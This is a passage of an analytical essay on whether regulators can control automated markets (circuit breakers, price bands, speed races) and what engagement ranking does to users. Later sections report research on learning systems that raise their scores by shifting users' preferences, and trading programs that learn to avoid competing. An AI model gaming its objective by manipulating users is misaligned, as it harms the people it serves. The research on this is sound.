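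## Can regulators and firms still change how automated markets behave?

Officials can stop a crash without knowing what caused it. In May 2010, the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds, months before anyone could explain the fall in prices, and the pause may have been enough to reverse it. Regulators and exchanges can also change the rules that programs trade under, and someone may be able to decide what markets are for, such as whether they should reward speed. A regulator with one of these three kinds of control may lack the others.

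### Halts, price bands and checks on orders

American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the previous year's crash. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops trading in all American shares and share options for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. onward, and rises in the index do not trigger halts.

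Market-wide trading halts are largely automatic, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms. A shared computer system checks the index every second and alerts the exchanges when the index crosses a threshold. After the halt, each share's main exchange holds an auction to find a new price.

The exchanges introduced price bands for single shares after the Flash Crash. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives the bands for shares worth more than $3 as 5% on either side of a reference price for large companies and 10% for others. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and changes only when that average moves by at least 1%.

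In an example from the exchanges' joint LULD Plan (short for "limit up-limit down"), a share with a reference price of $25.00 has bands at $23.75 and $26.25, and nobody can trade it outside them. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, buyers and sellers have 15 seconds to take or cancel every offer at that price. If any remain, trading in the share stops for at least five minutes. If instead the average price drifts down to $24.40, the bands move to $23.18 and $25.62.

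These bands would have prevented the worst trades of May 2010. With a reference price of $39.98, Accenture's shares could not have traded below $37.98 until the bands moved, let alone at one cent. But the bands limit only how fast a price can move, so a share that lost 4% every five minutes would stay inside them and be down 39% after an hour.

Pre-trade checks block orders that break limits on price or size before they reach an exchange. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* notes that American brokers run these checks under the SEC's Market Access Rule. Europe's RTS 6 rules also require them, along with a kill switch that lets a firm cancel all its waiting orders at once. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its faulty program ran, so stopping it early would have saved most of the money. Neither control would necessarily have stopped the selling program in the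 Flash Crash, because that program followed its operator's instructions and sold in many small pieces. Checking one firm's orders also cannot show whether the rest of the market can absorb them.

RTS 6 also requires firms to test their programs. Britain kept the rules after leaving the European Union, and its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, summarises them in *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). A firm must test whether a program works with the exchange's computers, behaves as intended, keeps working in a stressed market and avoids contributing to disorderly trading. It must then introduce the program in a controlled way, which some firms do by sending a few small trades first. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work.

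### When the safeguards got in the way

When American markets opened on 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy caused heavy selling. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets but trade like a single share, fell especially sharply. The price bands stopped trading 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of those halts were in just 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

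In a study for the SEC, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) used public data to look for the causes of the pauses. They compared trading volume in the first hour and the number of shares on offer at the open with the figures for the four previous Mondays. Funds with the largest jumps in volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds that lost the most liquidity were five times as likely to pause as those that lost the least. The selling and the withdrawal of offers both mattered, but the data did not show which traders had withdrawn.

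Some of the trouble came from the safeguards themselves. Precautions against extreme opening prices delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half the shares that the funds held, which made the funds harder to value. These delays cannot be the whole explanation, since a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also very volatile, although all Nasdaq shares opened on schedule.

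The reference price caused another problem. If nobody traded a fund in its opening auction, the exchanges used the midpoint between the first bid and ask. If a fund worth $50 had only a $30 bid and a $50 ask, its reference price would be $40. With the 10% bands that then applied to heavily traded funds in the first 15 minutes, nobody could trade above $44, so the safeguard would keep the price too low. According to the SEC, the exchanges found that most halts had occurred in securities with no opening trade. In July 2016 they began using the previous day's closing price in such cases. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that they also agreed on more consistent ways to halt and restart trading.

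The safeguards failed in a way nobody had planned for, but investigators found a specific fault and the exchanges corrected it within a year. This was an ordinary design failure that the exchanges and the SEC could still repair.

### March 2020 and April 2025

Before 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker had halted trading only once, in October 1997. In 2020, it halted trading four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread.

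| Date in 2020 | Time of the halt | Change in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

Each time, exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Prices then became less volatile. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the breakers had worked as intended, but its members included the exchanges that run the breakers, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts. Prices also still fell on bad news, as they did on 12 and 16 March.

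The Chicago exchange does not receive the automatic signal, so its staff listened to a conference call and halted share index futures by hand about a minute after each breach. Traders bought and sold about 4,400 futures and options contracts between the breaches and the halts. Later that year the exchange changed its rules so that futures would reopen five minutes before shares, giving traders a price to work from.

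American exchanges now test the market-wide circuit breakers every year. Some firms had to take part in the September 2025 test, according to MIAX's *2025 Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing on Saturday, September 13, 2025* (2025).

In April 2025, President Trump's tariffs caused another wave of selling. *The Trump Effect*, a report by the market data company BMLL, counts more than 80,000 interruptions to trading in single securities by safeguards in markets around the world on 7 April, compared with fewer than 1,000 in January. European regulators met that evening and discussed circuit breakers "working as designed" despite the large price movements, according to the minutes published by ESMA, the EU markets authority, as *Summary of Conclusions* (2025). Futures on Japan's Nikkei index reached a circuit breaker after falling 8% and then kept falling, according to Fidelity's *Ten trading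 days that shook financial markets*. On 10 April the S&P 500 came within 1% of a market-wide halt, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Brutal reversals in stocks shows perils of Trump tariff swings* (2025).

The American bands apply only during regular hours, but traders can also buy and sell shares overnight. In April and May 2025, they traded an average of 1,282 different securities each night, according to *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading*. Extending the daytime bands to overnight trading might cause needless halts, because few people trade at night.

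### Can a halt cause the fall it is meant to stop?

If investors expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it starts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect". An investor who cannot trade for 15 minutes cannot react to news, which makes holding shares riskier. As the index nears the threshold for a halt, some investors sell early, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. That brings the index closer to the threshold, which gives others a reason to sell.

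The researchers then examined trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased, much as the model predicts. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of the bad news that brings a market near a threshold.

In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold, which halted trading on two of its first four days and was quickly abolished. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustments to news and added to volatility. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that a tight threshold is especially likely to backfire in a market where prices normally move a lot. He also saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the American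 data for March 2020, so the halts there might not have been necessary.

The evidence from March 2020 is disputed. Research by the WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rushing to sell, and that prices became more informative afterwards. The WFE has an interest in showing that its members' safeguards work, but it studied actual halts, whereas most of the data in the other study come from days without one. Officials clearly can stop trading, but a badly chosen threshold could make prices less stable.

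The ability to stop trading has improved as markets have become more automated. Markets had no market-wide circuit breakers in 1987 and no price bands in 2010. Both were added later, and exchanges corrected faults in them after using them. This counts against the idea that successful automation steadily reduces control, at least when officials want to interrupt a crash.

### Can one firm leave the race for speed?

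A trading halt stops everyone at once, but slowing down alone is harder for a firm because faster rivals can take its outdated offers before it cancels them. The London study by Aquilina and colleagues helps show how much this costs.

The researchers got their data because Britain's regulator used its legal power to require the London Stock Exchange to hand over about 2.2 billion messages. A device outside the exchange's firewall had recorded them using a single clock. The researchers counted a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel the same offers at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) notes that the Chicago exchange's public feed still leaves out failed attempts, so outsiders cannot observe races there directly.

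The races were so close that in about 4% of them, random delays in the exchange's computers let a message win even though it had arrived slightly after the first loser's. Races account for 22% of trading volume in the largest companies' stocks, or 44% if attempts up to three thousandths of a second apart are counted.

Their estimate of $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide is extrapolated from nine weeks of British data. Under different assumptions, it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, when trading was unusually heavy, their central estimate is $7 billion. None of these figures includes futures, bonds or currencies, where similar races take place.

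Staying out of the race costs most investors little. Aquilina and colleagues say ordinary households need not worry about the cost when planning their savings. It matters more to large funds that trade often.

Market makers have a harder choice. The six firms that won most of the races did about 80% of the taking in them, but other firms had posted 58% of the offers taken. Slower firms were therefore still in the market. They lost money on those trades and made a little on trades outside races.

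Slow firms can also survive in the theory of the race. In the earlier example with five fast firms, ordinary investors paid a market maker 8 cents for each jump in the share's value. A slow market maker would collect the same 8 cents and lose all of it whenever the value jumped, because it would never win a race. It would break even, and so would the fast firms after paying for their equipment. This makes the prisoner's dilemma that Aldridge describes less severe, because a firm can survive without racing, at least in the model. But its refusal to race doesn't slow the others.

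### Speed bumps and periodic auctions

Exchanges have tried to weaken the race for speed with speed bumps, which delay orders by a fixed time. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 millionths of a second. Since every order waits the same time, the delay does not change who arrives first. It mainly benefits orders whose prices follow the midpoint between the bid and ask, because IEX can update those prices before a fast trader's order gets through the coil.

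Another design delays only traders who want to take an offer, which gives the firm that posted it time to cancel. This addresses sniping directly but treats some traders better than others. Aquilina and colleagues list speed bump proposals from IEX and four other markets between 2015 and 2019, and note that regulators have not reached a broad consensus on what to do about the race. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016. In 2020 it rejected a plan by Cboe's EDGA exchange to delay only orders that take liquidity, because Cboe had not shown that the plan would avoid unfair discrimination. An exchange that wants to reduce the advantage of speed may need to convince its regulator as well as its customers.

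Batch auctions have spread further in Europe. Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable* reports that continuous markets with public order books lost share between 2022 and 2025 to closing auctions, frequent batch auctions and direct trading with large dealers. Investors can avoid sniping on those trades by choosing a frequent batch auction, without waiting for a new law. But the speed race continues in the continuous markets that operate alongside these auctions, and only part of the lost share went to frequent batch auctions.

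Exchanges already know how to run auctions, since they use them to open the day and to restart trading after a halt. The main obstacle to replacing continuous trading is the income they earn from selling faster access. They have also built their computer systems around traders competing on speed. *Liquid Speed* (2019) estimates that as much as 90% of an exchange's high-capacity equipment sits idle for 90% of the day, waiting for brief bursts of messages. It argues that exchanges pay for this capacity because they can capture part of the fast traders' profits. Taiwan's exchange replaced its batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020.

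Whether the rules can be changed therefore depends on who wants the change. Exchanges and regulators fixed the price bands quickly when everyone stood to gain from fewer needless halts. The race for speed has lasted much longer because some firms and exchanges profit from it. American and European regulators have not required exchanges to adopt batch auctions, so nobody has tested whether regulators could enforce such a rule against the industry's opposition.

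### Supervising the firms and their AI

Regulators also influence trading through the firms that run the programs. In August 2025 the FCA published its review of ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade checks, and many ran them on internal servers so that a faulty order could not leave the firm. Some firms quickly added new episodes of market stress to their simulations.

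Firms varied more in how well they understood the programs. Some compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it, and some firms that used other companies' algorithms had a poor understanding of how they had been developed. Some firms' simulations were basic or covered too few kinds of market. The regulator obtained formal commitments from two of the ten firms, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). These are signs of weak oversight at particular firms, which they can correct by training staff and improving tests.

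European supervisors also found differences between countries. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, they checked firms' pre-trade controls across the EU, as Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* explains. The results led ESMA (2026) to publish guidance for national regulators in February. It covers pre-trade controls, testing and the use of outside suppliers, but is not binding. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading generally counts as algorithmic if a computer sets even one detail of an order, so a firm cannot avoid the rules by having a person step in.

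The guidance also covers AI. The EU's main trading law and RTS 6 do not mention it explicitly, but supervisors now expect firms to consider its influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*. This brings AI under existing duties without a new law, but it may miss harms that arise only from interaction between firms. In the simulations by Dou and his co-authors, programs learned to hold back from competing by responding to one another, and a firm testing one program against old market data would not see this.

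In April 2025, ESMA sent the European Commission a proposed standard for circuit breakers. Exchanges could choose between trading halts and price limits, but would have to review their settings regularly and publish the main ones, according to Global Trading's *Consolidated Tape data won't be mandatory for best execution quality assessment* (2025). The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025) adds that exchanges should base changes on statistical evidence where possible.

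### Who decides what markets are for?

All these controls are meant to keep trading orderly. Regulators and firms cannot use price bands to judge whether a share is worth its price, or pre-trade checks to judge whether a trade helps anyone outside the firm. European regulators also discussed the wider economy when they met on 7 April 2025, but the controls they reviewed could only keep trading orderly while prices adjusted to the tariffs.

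It is harder to say who could decide that markets should have less racing. Races make up about a fifth of trading in London's largest shares, but no regulator set out to produce that result. They arise because exchanges rank offers by price and then by time, a rule that Aquilina and colleagues trace to the days of human traders. A person on a trading floor could gain little from being a millionth of a second early. Exchanges kept the rule when computers took over, and it came to reward speed advantages that small.

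Legislatures and regulators have the authority to change how automated markets behave, for example by requiring auctions or taxing very short-term trades. Chin and colleagues do not count a power as control if the institution would not use it in practice. By that definition, legislatures and regulators have less control over the purpose of trading than their legal authority suggests. But they did not clearly have more control before automation, when specialists and floor brokers also profited from rules that suited them.

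Investors have kept more control over their own money. A pension fund can still decide which companies to own and for how long, whatever fast traders do in the meantime.

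## Can anyone say what engagement ranking does to people and culture?

After a market crash, investigators know how far prices fell. Nobody has a similar measure of how much angrier a feed has made its users or how much worse it has made a newspaper, and the companies that run the feeds hold most of the data. Facebook's internal research on its 2018 change to "meaningful interactions" is the most detailed evidence of what one of these companies knew.

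### What Facebook's staff found

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new formula favoured divisive posts. Hagey and Horwitz report that his example was a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about self-care and animals did poorly, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

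BuzzFeed relied on Facebook for readers, so Peretti had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's researchers saw something similar. An internal memo from that November, quoted by Metz, reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The author then looked at 13 other popular publishers and websites and concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments caused the clicks, since a controversial subject could attract both.

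Political parties had the same complaint. In April 2019, after a research trip to the European Union, Facebook staff reported that parties in several countries thought the new formula had changed politics for the worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the formula had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and felt trapped in negative campaigning. Some parties told Facebook they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

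These are the parties' own accounts, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its tone. Stars and Stripes (2021) carried a *Washington Post* report that compared the Polish claims with public data. Dominik Batorski, who founded a Polish analytics firm, found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas both positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections. The other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski studied only official pages, and much of the political fighting took place elsewhere. His data support the parties' claim that the incentive changed, but they don't support the claim that the main parties' official pages responded to it.

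Facebook's own tests are better evidence of cause. Its ranking formula raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. When staff reduced this effect for political and health posts, less false content spread, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely, but according to a memo by the head of the team, he would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful interactions".

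### How much the documents prove

According to the headline of Hagey and Horwitz's article, Facebook "got angrier". The documents they quote contain complaints, surveys, correlations and tests of parts of the formula, but no estimate of how angry users would have been without the 2018 change. The article also cites an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Both the clashes and the new formula could have contributed to that rise.

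Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. This is a good answer to the claim that Facebook caused all political division, but it does not show that the 2018 change did no harm.

Some of the leaked papers are also less authoritative than they look. A former employee who worked on the quality and safety of Facebook's content told Platformer (*The Facebook Papers' missing piece*) that many were casual posts on an internal network, often by people with no part in the decisions they discussed. Because the published versions hide most names and job titles, readers cannot easily tell which authors were well informed. This matters less for the April 2019 report and the tests of the formula, which came from staff whose job was to study these questions.

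The informal posts can still contain good arguments. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author thought ranking was probably good, since people used Facebook less as soon as the company turned it off. But the author also suspected that ranking had changed what it means to be friends on Facebook. When a feed hides dull posts, people can add distant acquaintances as friends without having to see those posts. "Friend" comes to mean someone who might one day share something interesting, and people share less about their own lives. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Facebook could not settle the matter by counting clicks, because the claim is about what people have stopped doing.

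Even the effect of ranking on revenue was not obvious. In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users. According to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021), those users had a worse experience, but Facebook made more money.

### A fault that lasted six months

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed that harmful posts were getting more views than they should. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), an internal report called the problem a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This does not mean half of what people saw was harmful. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) explains that a bug dating from 2019 was boosting posts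 by as much as 30% when the system should have demoted them.

The bug was an ordinary failure, like Knight Capital's, because the software did not do what Facebook wanted and Facebook repaired it. The repair took about six months, which Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, treats as a sign that nobody can run such a company properly, but one bug is weak evidence for that. Failures like this can last longer in a feed than at a broker, because a broker soon notices that it is losing money, while a feed can promote the wrong posts for months without any obvious loss to its owner.

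A Meta spokesman, quoted by Futurism, said the bug had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". If so, either the extra exposure did little harm or Meta's metrics did not measure it.

### What Twitter users saw and what they wanted

Outside researchers cannot test a platform's formula directly, but they can compare the feed it produces with another one. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

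The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations, which show how much answers typically varied in the chronological feed. Statisticians often call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
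| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more tweets like these | +0.06 |
| Wish to see more political tweets like these | −0.18 |

Both feeds reflected the same person's choice of accounts, so that choice alone cannot explain the extra anger. The answers also partly support Kleinberg's account of feeds based on wrong inferences about what users want. The ranking chose political tweets that people said they wanted less, but across all tweets they slightly preferred its choices.

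Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility overall, mainly because it left out tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as before. A platform that gave people what they asked for could therefore show them less of what the other side thinks. Because each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, the researchers could not tell whether people would have welcomed civil posts from opponents.

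Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study ran from 11 to 27 February 2023, which included the days when Twitter's engineers were boosting Elon Musk's posts. One person's tweets probably had little effect on averages over ten tweets per user. X has since replaced the whole ranking model, so the results are good evidence about Twitter in early 2023 but weaker evidence about X now. Later experiments have altered ranking on X or switched it off.

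### The 2020 election experiments

Milli and colleagues recorded how people felt just after reading a tweet. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ranking changes lasting attitudes. The researchers worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, they gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part a chronological feed instead of the ranked one.

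These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs, according to a summary of *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). So ranking had both good and bad effects on what people saw. After three months, the researchers found no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing party. Two related experiments also changed what people saw without noticeably changing their political attitudes, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

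Guess and colleagues concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of growing polarisation. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that Facebook had changed the ranked feed during the experiment. It had introduced emergency "break glass" measures, which Guess and colleagues did not report. After the election, they were therefore comparing a chronological feed with a ranked one that Facebook was managing more carefully than usual.

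Using a different Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% around the time of these measures. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy items for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. But the measures could have affected only the seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks that came after election day, which would put the gap without them at roughly 32%.

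This correction is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of false claims around the election could have affected their estimate. Their objection weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, though on these figures the ranking probably still helped somewhat.

The objection matters less for the finding about attitudes, but that finding is also limited. The project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why attitudes had not changed. In the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, they suggest that a few months may have been too short, or that people had already used the platforms for too many years.

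### YouTube and its viewers' own choices

Critics of YouTube once claimed that its recommendations led ordinary viewers toward extremism. To separate the effect of the recommendations from that of viewers' own choices, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts that copied real people.

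The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of American desktop users, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always playing the first video in the sidebar.

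On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did, and the difference was largest for heavy viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts watched far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

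This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube in early 2023 was pushing most viewers toward extremes. It does not show what happened before 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to recommend less "borderline" content. The accounts also squeezed months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers had no data from phones.

The comparison also treats what people watched as their own preference, although YouTube had already been recommending videos to them, perhaps for years, and may have shaped some of their tastes. An account that copies someone's history also copies those tastes, so the experiment cannot show where the tastes came from.

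### Can a feed change what people want?

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when a program would learn to raise its score by changing its users, as Russell described, instead of by predicting them better.

Their simplest test has no users. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The program is scored on its squared errors. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the average squared error now, but if the first number normally has a variance of 1, it lowers the next round's average squared error by 1.

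An ordinary learning program does not learn this trick, because it adjusts each prediction only to reduce the error on that prediction. Krueger and colleagues then trained several programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Programs that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier rounds afterwards, so they scored better and were more likely to be copied. Many of the surviving programs ended up using the trick, although nobody had changed what they were supposed to predict.

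This kind of selection, which resembles a company testing rival versions of its feed, also made users' interests change sooner, faster and further in a simulated news feed. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by moving programs between groups of users, so that no program could benefit later from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated feed. Because they built the simulation so that recommendations affect users' interests, it can show how selection strengthens that effect but not whether real users would change in this way.

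Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to measure such changes. They compare how much a user values the recommended items with how much the same user would have valued them if their tastes had developed "naturally". They approximate natural tastes by simulating a user who sees random recommendations. Suppose someone values three videos in turn at 5, 7 and 9, but with natural tastes would have valued them at 5, 5 and 4. A platform that tracks engagement would record a rise from 5 to 9. The proposed measure adds up the gaps, 0 + 2 + 5 = 7, and a large total is a warning that the feed may be changing the person.

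In their simulation, the program that planned for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on this measure than one that considered only the next choice. But the short-term program also shifted people's tastes, and scored 40% worse than a program that the researchers penalised for shifting them. Limiting a feed to short-term predictions, as the formulas at X and Facebook do, may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

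Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. The closest evidence from a real platform is a large randomised experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). In the experiment, a platform ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose, which changed some users' behaviour. The recommender learned from the new behaviour and changed those users' feeds, and the users remained more engaged after the campaign ended.

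The experiment shows that a real recommender can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. But the campaign, not the recommender, started the change, and the researchers suggest that such campaigns can reveal interests users already had. There still seems to be no direct evidence that a deployed feed has changed people's tastes because doing so raised its score.

### What experiments on individuals leave out

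Even a perfect experiment on individual users would miss some of the effect on culture. When researchers give a few thousand people a chronological feed, everyone else still has a ranked one. Publishers and politicians therefore keep writing for the ranked feed, and the people in the experiment read what they write.

Let *y*(*a*, *b*) be the share of hostile posts one person sees, where *a* is how the platform orders that person's feed and *b* is how it orders everyone else's. Each can be ranked (R) or chronological (C). The full effect of ranking is then

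*y*(R, R) − *y*(C, C) = [*y*(R, R) − *y*(C, R)] + [*y*(C, R) − *y*(C, C)]

The experiment measures only the first bracket. The second bracket is the effect of everyone else's ranked feeds on a person whose own feed is chronological.

Suppose creators would make 12% of their posts hostile if nobody had a ranked feed, but make 20% hostile because ranking rewards hostility. A chronological feed then shows 20% hostile posts and a ranked one shows 25%. An experiment comparing the two feeds finds a difference of 5 percentage points, but the full effect of ranking is 13, because the experiment misses the 8-point change in what creators post. Running it for longer would not help, because a few thousand participants are too few to change what creators gain from hostility. The change in what creators post could also be negative, if ranking led them to make better posts.

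The Polish party's account is a possible example. If the party made 80% of its posts negative because of Facebook's formula, its followers would have seen mostly negative posts from it whether their feeds were ranked or chronological. The 2020 experiments therefore cannot show whether ranking had already made politics more hostile for everyone, including people with chronological feeds.

Researchers can also learn from what creators do when a platform changes everyone's feed at once. In a working paper, Shen (2025) compared headlines that major American newspapers ran in print and online. The online headlines were more politically slanted and more emotional. When Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of online headlines immediately moved closer to the slant in print. The print headlines are a useful comparison because they came from the same newspapers but did not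 have to compete for attention on Facebook.

If Facebook's announcement caused the change, ranking had been influencing what newspapers wrote, an effect that an experiment on readers would have missed. But newspapers responded quickly, which counts against the idea that such changes are hard to reverse. Editors evidently still knew how to write less slanted headlines and did so when their incentives changed.

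Other studies of whole-platform changes have been less conclusive. One found that Republican parties' Facebook posts did better than Democratic ones after a shift in late 2018, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers said they could not identify the cause without seeing the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

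### Did anyone understand this before?

The companies themselves have lost some understanding of how their ranking works. In a document that Cameron and colleagues published, a Facebook employee laments the loss of an internal tool that had helped staff understand why a post ranked where it did. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the 2018 change might backfire. Facebook called its ranking system "incredibly complex" in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021).

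In other ways Facebook knew far more than earlier publishers. It can show some users a different feed and compare their reactions, which Mr Gates, the newspaper editor of 1950, couldn't do with his front page. Facebook's staff identified a part of the ranking formula that spread false content and measured what happened when they weakened it. Neither Mr Gates nor Facebook could say what their choices did to a whole culture, so publishers probably never had that understanding in the first place.

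Outsiders have more reason to say their understanding has declined, at least recently. Bagchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that since 2022 Facebook had not updated the dataset they used, and that X and Reddit had also become less transparent. Even when researchers do get data, the feed may change before they finish. Meta announced in 2021 that it would show people less political content, applied the policy worldwide by July 2022 and reversed it in January 2025. Giglietto (2026) writes in *Meta's Political Content Reduction Policy and Italian Parliamentarians' Facebook Visibility* that no independent researcher had yet measured how the policy affected elected officials' visibility. He measured it a year after the policy had ended, using 2.5 million posts obtained through Meta's own research tool.

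Some questions may now be impossible to answer. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not test whether YouTube led people toward extreme videos before 2019, because they would have needed to rebuild the site as it was then.

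## Can users, platforms and governments still change what feeds do?

Users, platforms and governments can change a feed without fully understanding what it does to a culture. A user can pick a different tab, a platform can re-rank posts, and a government can fine the platform or order a redesign. It is harder to show that any of these actions reliably produces the intended result.

### The controls that users have

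Instagram and Facebook have time-management tools to limit how long people scroll, including some that are on by default for teenagers. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) concludes that these tools are easy to dismiss and do not meaningfully reduce use. The Commission also thought that parental controls work only for parents with the skill and time to understand them. It had reached much the same view of TikTok's tools five months earlier, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. The Commission is building cases against Meta and TikTok, which dispute its findings. Its press release on Meta gives no figures for how much the tools reduce use.

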